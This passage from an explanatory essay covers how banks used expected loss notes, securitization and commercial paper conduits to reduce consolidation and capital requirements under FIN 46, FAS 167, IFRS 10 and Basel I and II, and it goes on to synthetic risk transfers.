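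The bank now has Cedar sell an outside investor an "expected loss note" for 10. The note pays high interest, but the investor bears the first 10 of any loss on the loans. The bank still covers the rest. The investor loses 10 in 21 percent of cases, or 2.1 on average, so whenever the loss occurs the investor is 7.9 worse off than average.

Investor's share: (0.21 × 7.9) ÷ 2.37 ≈ 1.66 ÷ 2.37 = 70%

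The investor is now the primary beneficiary, so the bank can leave Cedar out of its accounts. But in a crisis, the investor loses 10 and the bank loses 90. A note for 7.2 would have given the investor a bare majority.

The note has this effect because the calculation weights a crisis by its small probability, while the bank has promised to cover the full loss if one happens. The result is also sensitive to the probability of a crisis, which nobody can observe. If that probability is 3 percent and the probability of an ordinary year is 77 percent, the investor's share falls to 46 percent and the bank has to consolidate again.

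### Expected loss notes in practice

Many banks sponsored conduits, which issued short-term debt called commercial paper to buy companies' unpaid customer bills and other assets. According to a 2003 report in CFO, Citigroup's conduits held about $55 billion, Bank One's $39.5 billion and JP Morgan Chase's about $20 billion. FIN 46 at first seemed likely to force the banks to consolidate the conduits. By the time of the report, HSBC, Citigroup, Mellon, Fleet and Royal Bank of Canada had restructured at least some of theirs with expected loss notes.

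Mellon's conduit held $1.2 billion and had not come close to a loss in 12 years. Jonathan Widich, who managed the programme, told CFO magazine that this record implied an expected loss of zero, but "clearly zero wasn't going to cut it with the accountants". His team assumed that every asset a rating agency downgraded would default, added data on past corporate losses, and simulated thousands of combinations. The resulting expected loss was under 10 basis points (0.1%), or less than $1.2 million, which satisfied Mellon's auditors.

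The notes were cheap as well as small. In CFO's hypothetical case, expected losses are 20 basis points of the assets and the note's buyer wants a 25 percent return, so the note adds 5 basis points to the cost of financing, or $50,000 on a $100 million transaction, before legal and accounting fees.

Banks also considered a joint venture of three or more sponsors, none of which would bear a majority of the losses. This would have used a gap in the rule. As Asset Securitization Report's *VIEs and CDOs* explains, nobody consolidates if no party holds a majority of either the expected losses or the expected returns. But each bank would have taken on the credit risk of its competitors' customers.

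It is less clear whose balance sheet the assets went onto after a bank sold an expected loss note. *CFO* describes investors who were willing to put the conduit on their own balance sheets, and GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* reports a plan to have hedge funds consolidate. But Trott told the international board that banks had created the notes so that a conduit would have no primary beneficiary at all. He also asked whether conduits let banks run some operations off their books and turn interest income into fees.

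According to Asset Securitization Report's *Market leader Citigroup to set expected loss precedent*, Ronald Lott, who wrote FIN 46, worried that a sponsor might buy deteriorating assets out of its conduit before anyone officially classed them as impaired. The sponsor would then take losses ahead of the note's buyer, and the calculation would have missed them. Lott thought off-balance-sheet treatment might be inappropriate in that case.

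Some banks did consolidate. Wachovia brought $10 billion of conduit assets onto its balance sheet in July 2003, though it left open the option of restructuring some of them to get them off again by the end of September. The Federal Reserve's *Special Notice* on its banking data also records consolidations of VIEs in December 2003.

In a securitization, a bank sells pooled loans to a vehicle that issues securities against them. Most securitizations never came under FIN 46(R) because an older standard, FAS 140, exempted "qualifying" SPEs, which had to be largely passive and limited to a few permitted activities. Trott explains that the exemption rested on the assumption that such an entity was designed so that nobody controlled it. A bank could use a qualifying SPE for its credit card loans and an expected loss note for its conduit, and consolidate neither entity.

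### From expected losses to power

During the crisis, sponsoring banks bore almost all of the losses of their commercial paper conduits, many of which they had not consolidated. Dou, Ryan and Xie (2018), in *The Real Effects of FAS 166/167 on Banks' Mortgage Approval and Sale*, say that investors, bank regulators and the SEC, among others, complained that banks' accounts had not adequately shown these risks. In June 2009, FASB issued two new standards, which took effect at the start of 2010. FAS 166 abolished the exemption for qualifying SPEs, and FAS 167 replaced the test based on who bore the majority of expected losses.

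Under FAS 167, a company must consolidate a VIE if it has both the power to direct the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance and an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE. The company does not have to calculate expected losses, and if it does, it may not rely on the calculation alone.

Cedar's most important activities are probably choosing the loans and dealing with borrowers who stop paying. If the bank does both, it has the power, and the 90 it could lose in a crisis is plainly significant, so it consolidates Cedar even though the investor absorbs 70 percent of the expected losses. The investor also has a significant exposure, but it doesn't consolidate because it has no power over those activities.

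Power is harder to calculate than a share of losses, and FASB gives several rules for judging it:

- A company has power if it can direct the activities, whether or not it ever does so. This includes a right to step in only when something goes wrong, if that is when the important decisions arise.
- Another party's right to dismiss the decision maker counts only if a single party can use it alone.
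- If several unrelated parties must all consent to the important decisions, nobody is the primary beneficiary. If they direct different activities, the one directing the most important activities has the power.
- If a company's economic stake is much larger than its stated power, it may have more power than the documents suggest.
- Companies must disregard any term that has no substantive effect.

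A company must also count interests held by its "de facto agents", who include its employees and anyone who received an interest from it as a gift or loan. FIN 46(R) already had a similar rule, which would have settled whether Michael Kopper's stake in Chewco counted as Enron's. The Powers committee had found this uncertain.

The other large change was in when a company had to reconsider who should consolidate. FIN 46(R) had required this only after certain events, such as a change in the contracts or a sale of interests. Deloitte's *Briefing Document* contrasts this with the new standard, which requires ongoing reassessment. Under FIN 46(R), if Cedar's bank had put the chance of a crisis at 1 percent in 2005, a worsening market in 2007 would not by itself have required it to recalculate.

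### What came back onto banks' balance sheets

Dou and colleagues estimate that banks brought $811 billion of vehicles' assets onto their balance sheets under FAS 166 and 167, or 5.6 percent of all US banks' total assets. They collected the figures from 50 banks' filings for the end of 2010 and early 2011. Conduits held about 10 percent of the vehicles' assets, and other securitization vehicles, mostly credit card loan trusts, held 80 percent. The total may slightly overstate the change because the researchers assumed that no bank had previously consolidated any VIE.

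Bank regulators counted the assets in capital ratios as well, which lowered the affected banks' main risk-based ratio by about one percentage point on average. The banks' economic risk had not changed, so if accounts merely described a bank, its lending should not have changed either.

To find out whether it did, the researchers examined 4.66 million mortgage applications to 973 banks between 2005 and 2014. Thirty-three of these banks, which held 56 percent of the industry's assets, had to consolidate at least one vehicle. The researchers compared each bank's decisions before and after 2010, according to how much it had to consolidate. They also compared them with the decisions of banks whose securitized assets stayed off their balance sheets, to separate the effect of the accounting from the effect of securitizing loans.

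The figures below are for a bank whose newly consolidated vehicles held assets equal to 10 percent of its total assets.

| | Change after 2010 | Difference from a bank with the same share left unconsolidated |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage approval rate | 3.77% lower | 3.63% larger fall |
| Share of new mortgages sold | 11.13% higher | 13.13% larger rise |

Together, these changes reduced the mortgages on such a bank's balance sheet by 3.15 percent of its total assets. Only 0.55 points of that came from approving fewer loans, and the other 2.6 came from selling more loans, which moved much of the consolidating banks' mortgage risk to institutions with lower capital requirements or none.

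The financial crisis could also explain these results, because it hit large securitizing banks just before the rules changed. Dou and colleagues tested for this by pretending that the banks had consolidated the same assets in 2008, and found no significant effect on mortgage approvals or sales in 2008 and 2009. The effects after 2010 were also stronger at banks whose capital ratios had fallen more, which fits their explanation. But the evidence comes from a small number of very large banks. It is also indirect, because the new standards rarely made banks consolidate mortgage vehicles. The banks seem to have adjusted their mortgage business to make up for the credit card loans that had returned to their balance sheets.

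Dou and colleagues also summarise studies of other kinds of lending. Tian and Zhang (2016) found that eight banks with securitized credit card loans reduced those loans and improved their quality. Dou (2017) found that consolidating banks cut small business lending compared with other banks in the same county. The accounts seem to have become more informative for investors. *Did SFAS 166/167 decrease the information asymmetry of securitizing banks?* reports that the gap between what insiders and outside investors knew about these banks narrowed after the change.

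### The international version

Companies in the European Union and many other countries follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which was revising its own rules in the same years. In March 2010, IASB staff explained how the model it was developing would treat three securitizations, including a conduit with several sellers. The resulting standard, IFRS 10, was issued in 2011 and took effect in 2013.

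Under IFRS 10, an investor controls an entity if it has power over the activities that most affect returns, is exposed to variable returns, and can use its power to affect those returns. The last condition separates an owner from an agent, such as a fund manager who invests other people's money for an ordinary fee. The test is close to the one in FAS 167, but IFRS 10 applies it to every kind of entity. An American company must first decide whether the entity is a VIE, and if it isn't, consolidation depends on voting control.

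The companion standard, IFRS 12, requires a company to disclose its involvement with vehicles it does not consolidate, including their purpose, size and financing, its maximum exposure to loss, and any support it gave them without being contractually obliged to. US rules have similar requirements. If Cedar's bank had stayed under the old expected-loss test but made these disclosures, the notes to its accounts would have shown a maximum exposure of 990, even though none of Cedar's loans appeared on its balance sheet. Such disclosures show readers the amount at stake even when the company and its auditors have wrongly decided not to consolidate a vehicle, but they do not raise the bank's required capital.

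### Bright lines and judgment

Accountants use the term "bright line" for a numerical test, such as 3 percent of assets or a majority of expected losses. With a bright line, a company can know in advance what it has to report, and two auditors with the same figures should reach the same answer. The company also knows exactly how much it has to sell to avoid consolidating a vehicle. Dou and colleagues describe banks that sold interests just large enough, according to the banks' own models, to bear half of a vehicle's expected risks and rewards.

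FIN 46(R) gave companies an exact threshold to aim for, 50 percent, but the test was less predictable than that implies. Trott said there was no mechanical way to apply it and that companies could often evaluate a vehicle without calculating anything. When they did calculate, they had to choose the scenarios and probabilities. For a conduit like Mellon's, with no history of losses, the result depended mostly on those assumptions.

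The objections to a judgment about power were already clear in November 2008, when FASB held a public discussion of its proposals. According to the minutes (FASB, 2008), one participant, Mr. Barbieri, thought the changes were an improvement overall but added complexity because they lacked a clear principle of "control". He pointed out that a bank could properly account for a transfer of loans as a sale and then have to consolidate the vehicle that had bought them.

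Joshua Ronen and Kenneth Sagat (2009) raised a related objection in a letter to bank regulators, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*. They argued that some consolidated assets did not increase the bank's risk, and that the capital rules should treat them separately. For example, a bank that services a pool of loans may have power over it while outside investors bear most of the losses.

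Stock market evidence goes against them, at least for the average vehicle. In *Have SFAS 166 and SFAS 167 improved the financial reporting for securitizations?*, Ahn, Bonsall and colleagues found that after 2010 shareholders treated consolidated assets as just as risky for the bank as loans it had never securitized, even though the contracts seemed to pass much of the risk to others. They also found that shareholders did not treat assets that stayed off the balance sheet as a risk to the bank. Shareholders may have relied partly on the accounts to judge the risk, so this evidence is weaker than actual losses would be.

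Banks could still restructure around the power test. Ahn and colleagues document that some banks, particularly weakly capitalized ones, kept vehicles off their balance sheets by handing the servicing of the loans to third parties. These banks gave up more than they would have with an expected loss note, because they lost real influence over the treatment of borrowers in default. Ahn and colleagues consider this legitimate and in line with the intent of the rules. It changed the bank's business as well as its accounts, though the bank might still have kept some of the risk.

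FAS 167 also covered entities that FASB had not meant to include. A fund manager directs a fund's investments and often has a stake in its performance, so many managers would have had to consolidate funds that belonged to their clients. PwC (2014) says that most people who prepared or used accounts thought consolidating these funds would not be useful. FASB postponed the new test for such funds in 2010, so they stayed under the older risks-and-rewards approach.

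Another amendment, ASU 2015-02, ended the postponement. FASB (2015) kept both parts of the test but changed how it applies to partnerships, giving more weight to the limited partners' right to remove the general partner. According to EY, votes held by the general partner or parties acting for it do not count towards that right. While FASB was still working on the amendment, Deloitte warned in *FASB considers final amendments to its consolidation model* that a decision maker with a 20 percent stake in a vehicle might now have to consolidate it. Companies still have to judge which activities matter most and who directs them, as Meta did when it applied the power test to a joint venture that builds data centres for it.

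## Basel I: moving loans out of the capital ratio through securitization

Banks had begun moving loans into vehicles long before FIN 46, often because of a capital rule rather than an accounting one. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from twelve countries, agreed on Basel I, a common minimum capital requirement for international banks. It required as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a weak one. Banks could free capital by moving safe loans into vehicles, and they found ways to do so while keeping most of the risk.

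### Five risk weights

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) set minimum capital at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, which banks had to reach by the end of 1992. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and published reserves. The standard used only five risk weights.

| Weight | Main assets | Capital for a loan of 100 |
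|---|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; loans to central governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 0 |
| 10% | Some public bodies, if the national supervisor chose this weight | 0.8 |
| 20% | Loans to banks in the OECD | 1.6 |
| 50% | Mortgages on homes | 4 |
| 100% | Other loans to companies and households | 8 |

The Committee conceded that the weights involved "broad-brush judgements", but it wanted a simple system. To limit avoidance, it applied the ratio to a whole banking group, including its financial subsidiaries, and required a bank that sold loans but kept the credit risk to continue counting them. But a promise to lend for up to a year usually required no capital, which later made 364-day credit lines popular with banks that sponsored commercial paper vehicles.

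A bank also makes its own estimate, called economic capital, of how much capital a loan needs. Suppose it estimates 3 for a loan of 100 to a first-class company and 10 for the same size loan to a struggling one. Basel I requires 8 for both. The first-class company can borrow cheaply elsewhere, so its loan earns the bank only 0.4 a year after costs. That is a return of 13 percent on capital of 3, but only 5 percent on 8. The struggling company pays more interest, and Basel I requires less capital for its loan than the bank's own estimate.

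The simplest response is to make riskier loans. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine et al., 1999), an evidence review for the Basel Committee, calls this cherry-picking. If a bank lends less to BBB-rated companies and more to riskier BB-rated ones, its capital ratio stays the same while its risk rises. But it also gives up business with its best customers, whom it could continue to serve if it used securitization.

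### Three ways to keep the risk with less capital

David Jones, a Federal Reserve economist and member of the group behind that review, also described these techniques in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). Both works focus on how American regulators applied Basel I.

In the first technique, a bank securitizes a pool of loans through an SPE and protects the investors by agreeing to bear the first losses up to a limit. For example, it may lend the SPE a small sum that the SPE repays only after paying the investors in full. Regulators call the risk the bank keeps "recourse". According to Jackson and colleagues, support worth less than 4 percent of the pool could be enough to get investment-grade ratings for securities backed by consumer loans or good-quality company loans. They infer from such ratings that the investors usually took on very little credit risk.

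At first, American banks gained nothing from this, because they had to hold capital as though they had never sold the loans. In 1994 Congress told regulators that the requirement could not exceed the most a bank could lose under its contract. *Capital Treatment of Recourse, Direct Credit Substitutes and Residual Interests in Asset Securitizations* (2001), a rule issued by the four federal bank and savings institution regulators, describes the result. A bank that sold $100 million of credit card loans and kept the first $5 million of losses now needed $5 million of capital instead of $8 million.

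In the second technique, remote origination, the SPE made the loans itself with investors' money, and the bank gave the investors the same protection as before. Because the bank had never owned the loans, regulators treated its support as a "direct credit substitute", like a guarantee of somebody else's debt. The bank needed capital of only 8 percent of the amount it had guaranteed. Almost all commercial paper conduits worked this way.

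The third technique, indirect credit enhancement, replaces the explicit promise with other terms that shift risk to the bank. In a credit card securitization, the SPE normally uses cardholders' repayments to buy new card balances from the bank. Under an "early amortization" clause, it stops buying if losses pass a set level and pays the money to investors instead. The bank then has to finance its customers' new purchases, and other clauses can speed up the investors' repayment at its expense. As the investors are repaid early, the bank is left with a growing share of a worsening pool. Because the clause is neither a loan nor a guarantee, the bank sometimes needed no capital for it.

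### One pool under each technique

Suppose a bank has a $100 million pool of good loans to companies, with the possible losses shown below. The figures exclude interest and are in millions of dollars.

| | Ordinary outcome | Bad outcome | Severe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Loss on the pool | 0.6 | 4 | 10 |
| Paid by the bank if it bears the first 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
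| Paid by investors | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Expected loss here means the average loss, unlike in FIN 46(R), where "expected losses" measured shortfalls from the average.

Whole pool: (0.90 × 0.6) + (0.09 × 4) + (0.01 × 10) = 1.00

Bank's part: (0.90 × 0.6) + (0.09 × 4) + (0.01 × 4) = 0.94

| What the bank does | Capital required | Most it can lose | Share of expected loss it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the loans | 8 | 100 | 100% |
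| Sells them and keeps no risk | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Sells them and bears the first 4 of losses | 4 | 4 | 94% |
| Has an SPE make them and bears the first 4 | 0.32 | 4 | 94% |
| Relies on indirect enhancement alone | As little as 0 | No fixed limit | 94% if investors are equally well protected |

In the first technique, the bank has 4 of capital against a position that can lose at most 4, so the position itself is fully covered. But a bank's capital absorbs losses on all its assets, so the other 4 had also been available to cover losses on riskier loans. With remote origination, the position itself is not fully covered, because the bank loses 4 in the bad outcome and the rule required only 0.32 of capital.

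Jackson and colleagues illustrate the effect with a bank that has loans of 200 and capital of 24, a capital ratio of 12 percent. If the bank sells 42 of the loans and bears the first 2 of losses, its ratio rises to 13.9 percent. If an SPE makes those loans instead and the bank still bears the first 2 of losses, the ratio is 15 percent. The ratio would also be 15 percent if the bank sold 40 of the loans and kept none of the risk, so a reader cannot tell from the ratio alone whether investors or the bank will bear the losses.

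### The scale of the practice

Federal Reserve staff estimated that by March 1998, securitization programmes sponsored by the ten largest US bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of securities and commercial paper outstanding, not counting those backed by mortgages. On average, this was more than 12 percent of the companies' risk-weighted assets and 25 percent of their loans. For several companies, it approached 25 percent of risk-weighted assets and 50 percent of loans. Jones's article and the Basel Committee's review both use this estimate, so they are not independent sources for it.

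The estimate measures securitization, which banks also used to get cheaper or more varied funding. But it omits cherry-picking, privately placed deals and some uses of credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. For Europe, Jackson and colleagues cite a rating agency's figures that show new structured finance growing from $8.5 billion in 1995 to more than $41 billion in 1997, but the figures also cover companies other than banks.

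Banks could also reduce their capital requirements by exploiting the boundaries between Basel I's categories. A three-month loan to a first-class company required 8 percent capital. After a 1997 rule change, the same company's three-month commercial paper could require as little as 0.25 percent if the bank held it for trading. A loan to a bank outside the OECD had a risk weight of 20 percent if it ran for 11 months and 100 percent if it ran for 13. Jackson and colleagues thought it too early to judge the effect of the 1997 change. But among countries with equal credit ratings, they found that lending to those outside the OECD was more heavily short-term.

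### A safety valve or a hollow ratio

Jones argued that arbitrage could work as a safety valve. When a rule requires far more capital for a safe loan than the risk justifies, securitization lets banks stay in a business they would otherwise leave to lenders without the same requirement. A crackdown that left the risk weights unchanged would have pushed safe loans out of banks altogether, so he favoured bringing the requirements closer to the actual risks.

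The Basel Committee's review accepts that the weights gave banks a reason to move safe loans, but focuses on the effect on the capital ratio. The average ratio of major banks in the leading industrial countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, which seemed to be a success for Basel I. But by 1999, Jackson and colleagues concluded that arbitrage was making some large banks' ratios less meaningful and hard to compare. The loans these banks kept could be riskier and less varied than the ones they securitized.

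Jones's defence fits the first technique better than the second. In the first, the bank holds 4 of capital against the first 4 of losses, which corrects an excessive requirement for a safe pool but leaves less of a cushion for other loans. The second lets the bank bear the same losses with only 0.32 of capital, so the requirement goes from excessive to inadequate. Nobody had shown whether banks used the freed capital to take more risk overall. One study in the review found that the riskiness of large American banks' assets doubled between 1981 and 1986, after the United States introduced minimum ratios. But risk rose as much at banks that already had plenty of capital, and the study did not adequately account for other causes.

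### The 2001 recourse rule

The American agencies issued their rule in November 2001, seven years after first proposing to change how they treated direct credit substitutes. They wrote that banks were "taking advantage of this anomaly" by covering the first losses of commercial paper conduits that lent directly to companies. The new rule treated a guarantee on an SPE's loans much like recourse on loans the bank had sold. In the example, the capital requirement for remote origination would generally rise from 0.32 to 4, unless a credit rating or an approved internal rating justified less.

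The rule also raised the capital requirement for some of the interests banks kept after selling risky loans. Previously, a bank that sold $100 million of credit card loans but agreed to bear the first $10 million of losses needed only $8 million of capital, the same as if it had not sold the loans. Under the rule, it generally needed $10 million. Banks objected that selling the loans could require more capital than keeping them. The agencies replied that investors tended to demand that banks keep a large share when the loans were poor.

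Regulators also worried about "interest-only strips", which entitle the bank to any interest left over after the SPE has paid its investors and costs. When a bank sold loans, it often recorded the estimated value of this future income as an immediate profit. This increased its capital, even though the estimate depended on the bank's own forecasts of defaults and early repayments, usually with no market price to check them against. For strips that protected investors, the rule required banks to deduct from core capital any amount above 25 percent of that capital, and to hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of the rest.

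The agencies said they would look at the economic substance of a deal. They refused to exempt "overcollateralization", where the SPE holds more loans than it needs to repay investors, because banks could have relabeled other retained interests as overcollateralization. If a bank sold a retained interest and then insured the buyer against losses on it, the bank had to hold capital as if it still owned the interest.

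The agencies left indirect enhancement largely alone. In 2000 they had proposed a capital charge on credit card securitizations with early amortization clauses, but every commenter opposed it. The commenters argued that banks face similar risks in other businesses and would have to fund customers' future borrowing even without a securitization. The agencies dropped the charge but said the existing rules did not fully capture the risk.

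### Finer weights under Basel II

In 2004 the Basel Committee agreed on Basel II, which weighted company loans by credit rating, from 20 to 150 percent. With a supervisor's permission, a large bank could instead calculate its capital requirement from its own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default. Both changes made securitizing safe loans less rewarding. But a bank now gained by getting an asset just over the threshold for a better rating, and a bank using its own estimates needed less capital if those estimates were optimistic.

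Securities also received weights based on their ratings, as they had under the American rule of 2001. Suppose the companies in the $100 million pool have no credit ratings, so their loans are weighted at 100 percent. One bank sells the pool to an SPE but bears the first $4 million of losses and holds $4 million of capital against them. A second bank buys the other $96 million as AA-rated securities, which have a weight of 20 percent.

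Second bank's capital: 96 × 20% × 8% ≈ 1.5

Together the two banks hold about 5.5 of capital against loans that would have required 8 if either had kept them, although they still bear all the losses. After the 2008 crisis, the Committee raised the requirements for securitized assets.

### Synthetic risk transfers

Banks now often lower their capital requirements without selling the loans. In a synthetic risk transfer (SRT), the loans stay on the bank's balance sheet while a guarantee or credit derivative passes part of their risk to investors (*The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers*, BIS Quarterly Review, March 2026).

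A synthetic risk transfer usually reverses the first Basel I technique, because the investors take the early losses and the bank keeps the later ones. If investors cover the first $8 million of losses on the $100 million pool, the bank loses only $2 million in the severe outcome. Its expected loss falls from $1 million to $20,000, though it has to pay the investors for the protection. *The hidden risks from synthetic risk transfers*, a summary of European Central Bank (ECB) research on the investment blog klementoninvesting, puts the typical cut in required capital at 85 to 90 percent, which would leave the bank needing about $1 million instead of $8 million. If the investors can pay, the deal really does transfer most of the risk.

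An 8 percent layer is close to actual practice. IACPM's *Global SRT Market Overview 2025*, a survey by an association of credit portfolio managers, reports €30 billion of protection sold in 2025 on €378 billion of loans, or about 8 percent. Estimates of the total differ because they cover different countries and dates.

| Source | Loans with SRT protection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| IACPM | €717 billion, then €905 billion | Banks in its survey, end of 2024 and end of 2025 |
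| Basel Committee, as summarised by Mondaq | About €750 billion | Canada, euro area, UK and US |
| BIS article, as reported by Bloomberg | Almost €800 billion | End of 2024 |
| ECB, as reported by Jakubowski | About €630 billion | Euro area banks, reported in November 2026 |

The IACPM (2026) figures imply growth of 26 percent in a year, but the market is still small next to banks' total lending. Mondaq's *Basel Committee Publishes Report On Synthetic Risk Transfer Markets* puts the protected loans at 1.1 percent of bank assets. According to Bloomberg's *Watchdogs Should Incorporate SRTs Into Stress Tests, BIS Says*, SRTs raised the core capital ratios of the banks that used them by about 0.43 percentage points, compared with average ratios of 14 to 16 percent.

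*Securitisation exposures surge 80% at European banks as risk density falls* (Buttle, 2026) reports that European banks' securitization exposures grew by 80 percent over four years, while their risk-weighted securitization assets grew by only 52 percent. This implies that the average risk weight fell by about 16 percent. Banks may have moved into safer positions or found structures that the rules treat more favourably, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

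Supervisors are not very worried about the deals themselves. The Basel Committee (2026) finds that recent SRTs appear more prudently structured and managed than securitizations were before the 2008 crisis, but wants supervisors to keep monitoring them. In *Recycling Risk*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues (2025) also consider the risks contained for now. They warn that protection can expire when investors are unwilling to renew it, and the bank would then need capital it had already used to support other loans.

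Most of the concern is about who provides the protection. In November 2026 the ECB warned that banks increasingly depend on investors outside the banking system (Jakubowski 2026, *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market*). Some of those investors borrow from banks, and ECB research summarised by klementoninvesting estimates that such loans finance about 29 percent of SRT volume. If a fund in the example borrows 5 of its 8 from a bank and has no other assets, a loss of 4 uses up the fund's own 3, and the bank loses the remaining 1. Part of the risk has then returned to a bank, though not necessarily the one that bought the protection.

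The same research finds that banks use SRTs more for riskier loans, which now require more capital, and monitor those loans less closely afterwards. Under Basel I, by contrast, banks had the most to gain from securitizing safe loans.

In many countries, a supervisor can reduce or refuse the capital relief for an SRT at any time during its life. According to Mondaq, the total relief a bank can obtain from SRTs is generally not limited, with some exceptions in the United States.

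## Bank-sponsored commercial paper vehicles, 2004 to 2008

Commercial paper conduits fell under FIN 46 for accounting and Basel I for capital. When banks faced the prospect of bringing conduits onto their balance sheets under FIN 46, American regulators let them leave the assets out of their risk-based capital ratios anyway. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) reports that the market then doubled, from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. In August 2007 investors began refusing to buy new paper. The sponsoring banks bore nearly all the losses, though they had held little or no capital against the assets.

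### How a conduit works

A conduit is an SPE that finances long-term assets with very short-term debt. The assets typically take three to five years to pay off. The debt, asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP), usually matures in 30 days or less. Its main buyers are money market funds, which invest cash that their customers may want back at any time. When paper matures, the conduit sells new paper to repay it. The conduit makes money because the assets usually pay more interest than the paper costs.

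A bank-sponsored commercial paper vehicle has no employees or offices, according to *Revenge of the Steamroller* by Arteta, Carey and colleagues. The sponsor usually manages the assets and keeps most of the income left after costs. Banks developed conduits in the early 1980s to give their customers cheap financing for unpaid bills and leases, according to *ABCP 2.0* by Mohan, Manbeck and colleagues. By 2007 many conduits also held mortgages, or securities that other institutions created from pools of loans.

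If the market stopped buying new paper, a conduit could repay the old paper only by selling its assets quickly. Money market funds therefore wanted a promise of support from a party with more money, usually the sponsor. Acharya and colleagues sorted these promises into four types, using reports from the rating agency Moody's that covered nearly every conduit.

| Type of guarantee | What the sponsor promises | ABCP covered, January 2007 |
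|---|---|---|
| Credit | To repay maturing paper whatever happens to the assets | $160 billion (13%) |
| Liquidity | To repay maturing paper unless the assets are in default | $753 billion (61%) |
| Extendible notes | The same, but the conduit may first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $231 billion (19%) |
| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | Liquidity support for the paper, but none for the vehicle's longer-term debt | $93 billion (7%) |

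Commercial banks sponsored 74 percent of the paper. Citigroup was the largest sponsor, with $92.7 billion, slightly more than its core capital of $90.9 billion. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $68.6 billion, more than twice its core capital.

In practice, a liquidity guarantee protected investors as well as a credit guarantee did, even though it lapsed once the assets defaulted. The contracts usually defined default as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in late payments above a set level, and both took long enough that investors could be repaid before the guarantee lapsed.

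Suppose a conduit has issued 100 of paper and bad news cuts the value of its assets to 90. Investors refuse to buy new paper, and all the old paper matures within about a month. Because the assets are still not in default under the contract, the sponsor has to pay 100 for assets worth 90, and the investors lose nothing.

### Capital for $10 billion of assets

Under Basel I, a bank calculated the capital it needed for a promise to lend by multiplying the promised amount by a "credit conversion factor", then applying the usual risk weight and the 8 percent minimum. The factor was 50 percent for commitments of more than a year and zero for shorter ones, on the reasoning that a bank can decline to renew a short commitment if the borrower weakens. So banks wrote their liquidity lines for 364 days and renewed them every year.

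That reasoning hardly applies to a conduit. Its paper matures within weeks, so if investors stop buying new paper, the conduit will draw on the line long before the bank can decline to renew it.

The table shows the capital a bank needed for $10 billion of loans with a risk weight of 100 percent. The last row reflects a change that regulators made in 2004.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Capital |
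|---|---|---|
| Bank holds the loans | $10 billion × 8% | $800 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $10 billion × 100% × 8% | $800 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity line of more than a year | $10 billion × 50% × 8% | $400 million |
| Conduit with a 364-day line, before the change | $10 billion × 0% × 8% | 0 |
| Conduit with a 364-day line, after the change | $10 billion × 10% × 8% | $80 million |

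Most conduits with liquidity lines also had a small credit guarantee, covering 5 to 10 percent of the assets. If the bank guarantees 10 percent of $10 billion in assets, the later rule requires $80 million of capital for the guaranteed $1 billion and $72 million for the other $9 billion, or $152 million in all.

The saving was smaller for safer assets. By 2004, a bank needed $160 million of capital to hold $10 billion of AAA-rated securities directly, at their 20 percent risk weight, and $16 million to provide a 364-day line to a conduit that held them.

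Acharya and colleagues estimate the saving to a bank by assuming that shareholders expect to earn 5 percentage points more than short-term lenders. Holding 8 percent capital then costs an extra 0.4 percent of assets a year (8% × 5%), or $40 million on $10 billion. Figures from Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon suggest that a sponsor earned only about 0.1 percent, or $10 million. The conduit would therefore have lost the bank $30 million a year with full capital, but it earned $10 million with none and would have earned about $6 million at the later charge. The calculation relies on two banks' disclosures and treats revenue as profit, but the gap between $40 million and $10 million is wide enough that moderate errors would not close it.

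### The 2004 exclusion

FIN 46 put this saving at risk, because the requirement for a consolidated conduit would return to $800 million.

The four agencies behind the 2001 recourse rule acted before that could happen. In October 2003 they temporarily allowed banks to exclude conduit assets from their risk-weighted assets, even if FIN 46 had put those assets on the balance sheet. They extended the exemption the following April. On 20 July 2004 they announced that it would be permanent (Federal Reserve press release, *Agencies Issue Final Rule on Capital Requirements for Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs*, 2004).

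In the 2004 rule, *Consolidation of Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Programs and Other Related Issues*, the agencies argued that requiring capital against the whole pool would be excessive. A sponsor's risk, they said, was usually limited to the credit guarantees and liquidity lines it provided, and the companies selling assets to the conduit often absorbed the first losses. This was a reasonable argument for a conduit that held unpaid bills bought from companies that bore the early losses. But the liquidity lines often covered all of a conduit's assets, so confining the sponsor's risk to those lines did not reduce it much.

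The agencies recognised part of the problem, writing that a sponsor might have to buy assets from a conduit "at the first sign of deterioration", which exposed it to credit losses even under a short-term line. They had proposed a conversion factor of 20 percent for such lines. Seven commenters called this too high, and six of them suggested 5 to 10 percent, citing the low losses so far. The agencies settled on 10 percent, adding that this was closer to the amount of capital that banks themselves held against the lines.

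Regulators also tried to stop banks from passing off credit guarantees as liquidity lines. If a line could pay for assets more than 90 days overdue, or for rated securities that had fallen below investment grade, the bank had to treat it as a guarantee and hold full capital against it. Regulators had proposed a 60-day limit, but banks objected that many late credit card payments eventually arrive. The test did not cover the usual arrangement, in which investors left and the sponsor paid them while the assets still looked sound.

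The 2004 rule was slightly stricter than the earlier rules, which had required no capital for a 364-day line, but it required about 90 percent less capital than FIN 46 would have led to. The agencies expected it to affect about 18 banking organisations.

### How sponsors responded

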